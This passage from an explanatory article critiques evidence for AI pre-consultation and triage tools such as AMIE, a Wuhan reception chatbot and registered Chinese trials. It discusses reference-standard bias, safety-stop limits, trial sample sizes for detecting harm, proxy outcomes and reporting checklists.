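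The chart review is a much better reference standard than a department tag on a website, but it wasn't fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer was the judgement of a clinician who had often read AMIE's list before the visit. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions and the patient got better, the review would count that suggestion as correct. This is a mild form of incorporation bias. AMIE did somewhat better on the unconfirmed cases than on the 46 with a confirming test, though the difference could be due to chance or to the unconfirmed illnesses being simpler.

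Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians'. Three physicians rated each case without being told which were AMIE's, and the researchers used the middle score. There was no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The clinicians had important advantages because they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's conversation. To hide which list of diagnoses came from AMIE, the researchers shortened the longer list in each case, which was usually AMIE's. This only partly worked. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and identified it correctly in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right.

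Clinicians returned 60 surveys about the visits. In 16 of them, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they rated it helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. A hospital that evaluates only the quality of the written history would miss that some clinicians don't get a chance to read it.

### What no safety stops can show

One of seven physicians supervised each conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed or asked to end the session, or if what AMIE said might cause clinical harm. No supervisor stopped a conversation, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE was "conversationally safe" under these conditions.

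This result can't show that harm is rare. Finding no events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, by the same calculation used for the 40 rated histories. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3% of those would be about 43.

The supervisors also spoke up three times. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. A triage system ought to do the first two itself. If all three remarks count as safety events, the rate is 3%, with an interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Supervisors spoke to every patient afterwards to correct any mistakes, so the study measured the safety of AMIE with a doctor in attendance.

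Screening excluded the patients whom AMIE could have harmed most. Even without screening, a group of 100 patients might well have included no emergencies, because emergencies are rare.

Safety stops are also not a measure of harm. A patient who leaves a calm, polite conversation falsely reassured may come to harm two weeks later, and a supervisor who was also reassured would have no reason to intervene. Detecting this harm requires follow-up and a comparison group, since some patients do badly whoever takes their history. Brodeur and colleagues followed up their patients but had no comparison group. They describe their work as a feasibility study, and it was a sensible step before a larger trial.

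### Losing sight of the patient

The visit-preparation trial by Tan and colleagues, published in October 2026, compared a guided agent with a plain chatbot. Three primary care clinicians, who didn't know the study's design, rated 272 completed sessions. They judged the preparation comprehensive throughout in 67.2% of sessions with the guided agent and 50.6% with the plain chatbot. They rated every step medically safe in 93.7% of the guided agent's sessions and 96.4% of the plain chatbot's, a difference that chance could explain.

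People who used the guided agent also felt better prepared (73.8% vs. 57.0%). But clinicians' ratings of the sessions didn't correlate significantly with patients' ratings. A patient can be satisfied with a session that a clinician considers incomplete, so neither rating can replace the other.

Losses after randomisation weaken the trial's evidence. It randomised 5,960 participants, but only 1,656 started a session. Tan and colleagues then excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health, started in the wrong part of the app or from ineligible people, which removed 63% of the plain chatbot's conversations and 54% of the guided agent's. Unequal losses like these can undo the comparability that randomisation provides. For example, 35.2% of the guided agent's remaining users were preparing for a specialist visit, against 22.7% of the plain chatbot's.

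Fourteen days later, participants were asked in the app what had happened. They answered for 95 of the 866 conversations, and only 59 of those respondents had seen a clinician. Among these, 78.3% of the guided group and 69.2% of the 13 people in the control group said the visit had matched the expectations the agent had set. The 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the guided agent might have been much better or clearly worse.

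Outcomes are typically harder to measure than ratings. Nearly everyone who finishes a conversation can rate it immediately, but most people don't reply to a follow-up two weeks later. A hospital can track outcomes more easily than an app because its own records show which patients came back.

### A reception desk in Wuhan

An earlier trial came closer to department triage. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024) compared reception nurses working with a chatbot to nurses working alone, in 2,164 patient enquiries. According to Yale Scientific, the trial took place in a Wuhan hospital, and the team built the chatbot from about 35,000 conversations between patients and reception nurses. Patients asked which department to visit in 828 of the enquiries. Many of the others were about practical matters, such as where to find a mask or print an invoice.

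On those enquiries, evaluators rated nurses' answers much higher with the chatbot than without it for completeness (4.44 against 3.40) and empathy (4.22 against 3.30). Accuracy (4.18 with the chatbot and 4.22 without) and safety (3.85 and 3.92) did not differ significantly. Across all enquiries, patients had to repeat a question in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and 14.4% without.

An alert system designed to flag chatbot answers that needed a nurse's attention caught 34 of 40 such cases, a sensitivity of 85.0%. In one published example, a parent reported that a coughing child had begun to wheeze and was suddenly struggling to breathe. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department. The chatbot first directed them to paediatrics on the third floor and only then mentioned the emergency department. Although paediatrics is a reasonable department for a child with asthma, the chatbot's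 answer received 1 out of 5 for safety.

The chatbot is several generations behind current models, so the trial is mainly of historical interest, though its choice of outcomes is still common. The published results cover answer quality and patient satisfaction, but not how many patients ended up in the wrong department.

### How many patients would a trial of harm need?

Suppose that 1.0% of patients suffer serious harm from being sent to the wrong place or seen too late, and that a pre-consultation system would halve this to 0.5%. A trial needs enough patients to distinguish the two rates. The usual formula for the number in each group is

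n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.010 and 0.005, the answer is about 4,700 patients per group, or 9,400 in all. Even then, the result would depend on about 47 harmed patients in one group and 23 in the other.

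The table compares this with other outcomes. The rates for wrong registrations and cancellations come from the before-and-after comparisons in Guangzhou and Shanghai described earlier. The first row uses the corresponding formula for averages.

| Outcome | Without the system | With it | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation, as in the PreA trial | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes | 62 |
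| Registration in the wrong department | 0.68% | 0.12% | 2,000 |
| Serious harm | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Serious harm, if ten times rarer | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| Cancelled registration | 3.83% | 3.53% | 62,000 |

The PreA trial had 11 times as many patients as it needed to detect the time saving it found, but only about a seventh of the number needed to detect a halving of serious harm from 1.0% to 0.5%. If PreA had reduced harm by that much, the trial would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Tao and colleagues planned the trial around its primary outcomes, and they don't claim to have shown an effect on harm.

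A trial would be no smaller if a hospital wanted only evidence that the system does no harm. If the true rate is 1.0% in both groups, ruling out a rise to 1.5% takes about 6,200 patients per group.

A trial also needs many more patients if some of those offered the system never use it. The fair comparison is between everyone offered the system and everyone not offered it, because the people who choose to use it may be younger or less ill. If only half use it, harm in the offered group falls to 0.75% instead of 0.5%, and the trial needs about 21,800 patients per group.

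### Cheaper outcomes

Researchers can learn a lot from events that are more common than serious harm. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the tradeoff: outcomes that the software affects more directly are easier to attribute to it, but they matter less to patients than outcomes such as mortality, which have many other causes.

Researchers could measure department triage by counting patients whose first doctor sends them to another department, which hospital records usually show. But transfers have the same weaknesses as record labels, since a patient who is transferred may have been right to see the first doctor, and a doctor in the wrong department may treat the patient anyway. Clinicians who don't know which group each patient was in should therefore review a sample of cases, including some patients who weren't transferred.

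Repeat visits can reveal a problem that the first doctor missed or misunderstood, but researchers would need to separate planned check-ups from unplanned returns for the same complaint. In China, a dissatisfied patient can go straight to a different hospital, and the first hospital's records won't show that visit. Phoning patients after two weeks would identify some of those who went elsewhere.

For history-taking, Sorin and Klang propose measuring the share of patients whose main symptom or concern is missing or wrongly described after the intake. Researchers would first ask every patient the same neutral question, such as what they would like to discuss that day, and later check the answer against the record. The patient's answer would show what the history left out, which raters can miss when they see only the finished history. Such a study could be affordable, since about 320 patients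 per group would be enough to detect a drop from 15% to 8% in the share of patients with a missing concern.

None of these outcomes can replace a measure of harm. In the earlier example of two systems with the same accuracy, System B's developers fixed 80 clinic mix-ups but none of its ten missed heart attacks. A trial that counted only transfers would have shown a large improvement. Even if a trial's main outcome is something easier to measure, it should also record every death, emergency visit and unplanned admission, and have clinicians judge whether the triage or the history contributed. A single trial will rarely have enough of these events to support a firm conclusion, but trials that define them in the same way could be combined.

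### Trials that plan to look further

Some newer trials include such outcomes. Chen (2025) registered *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, a two-week trial at a Chinese hospital with 210 doctors and about 1,200 patients a day. Some patients with an online appointment would receive a link to a chatbot before the visit. The researchers planned to track admissions and follow-up visits, as well as visit length, prescriptions and tests. The registry entry gives no results.

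A doctor who sees several well-prepared patients in a morning may start to question unprepared patients differently, which would distort a comparison between the two groups. To address this problem, which the PreA trial couldn't, Chen's team assigned a third of the doctors to see no patients with the link. Comparing those doctors' patients with the other doctors' unprepared patients would show whether habits had changed.

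At full size, the study would include up to 16,800 patients over the two weeks, and about 5,600 of them would have the link. That might be enough to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% if all of them opened the link, but far too few if half did.

*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, another registered trial in China, includes referrals and follow-up visits among its outcomes. It randomises individual visits to the usual workflow or one of two kinds of AI help. One supports triage and summarises the patient's answers, while the other also suggests diagnoses and drafts the complete note. Comparing the two could show whether any benefit comes from the history or from the diagnostic suggestions, which PreA delivered together.

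Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a larger study, which randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five experimental agents for symptom interviews. The study can show which agent interviews best, but not how the agents compare with ordinary care, because everyone was assigned to an agent. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a trial with the American telehealth company Included Health, which Google has since said is under way.

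### What authors should report

Three checklists set out what most studies of this kind should disclose. A study can satisfy all three and still be too small or lack a control group.

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. It covers the exact model and version, the instructions and settings, the source and dates of the data, how people labelled the data, and how well the labellers agreed. Brodeur and colleagues followed it. They reported, for example, that they switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. The 90% figure therefore combines results from two models.

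DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of a decision-support system in live clinics. It concentrates on who uses the system, how the system fits into their work, whether they follow its advice, what changed during the study, and what errors and harms occurred. It is meant to bring out details such as AMIE's five system failures and the 16 surveys from clinicians who hadn't read the transcript.

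STARD-AI, which extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, is the checklist most relevant to a department-accuracy figure. Authors following it should explain why they chose their reference standard and whether the people applying it knew the test's result. They should account for every case between collection and analysis, tabulate the test's answers against the reference standard, and describe how they prepared their data. If Yu and colleagues followed it, they would fill the main gaps in their account of their filter and say whether the reviewers could see the model's choice of department.
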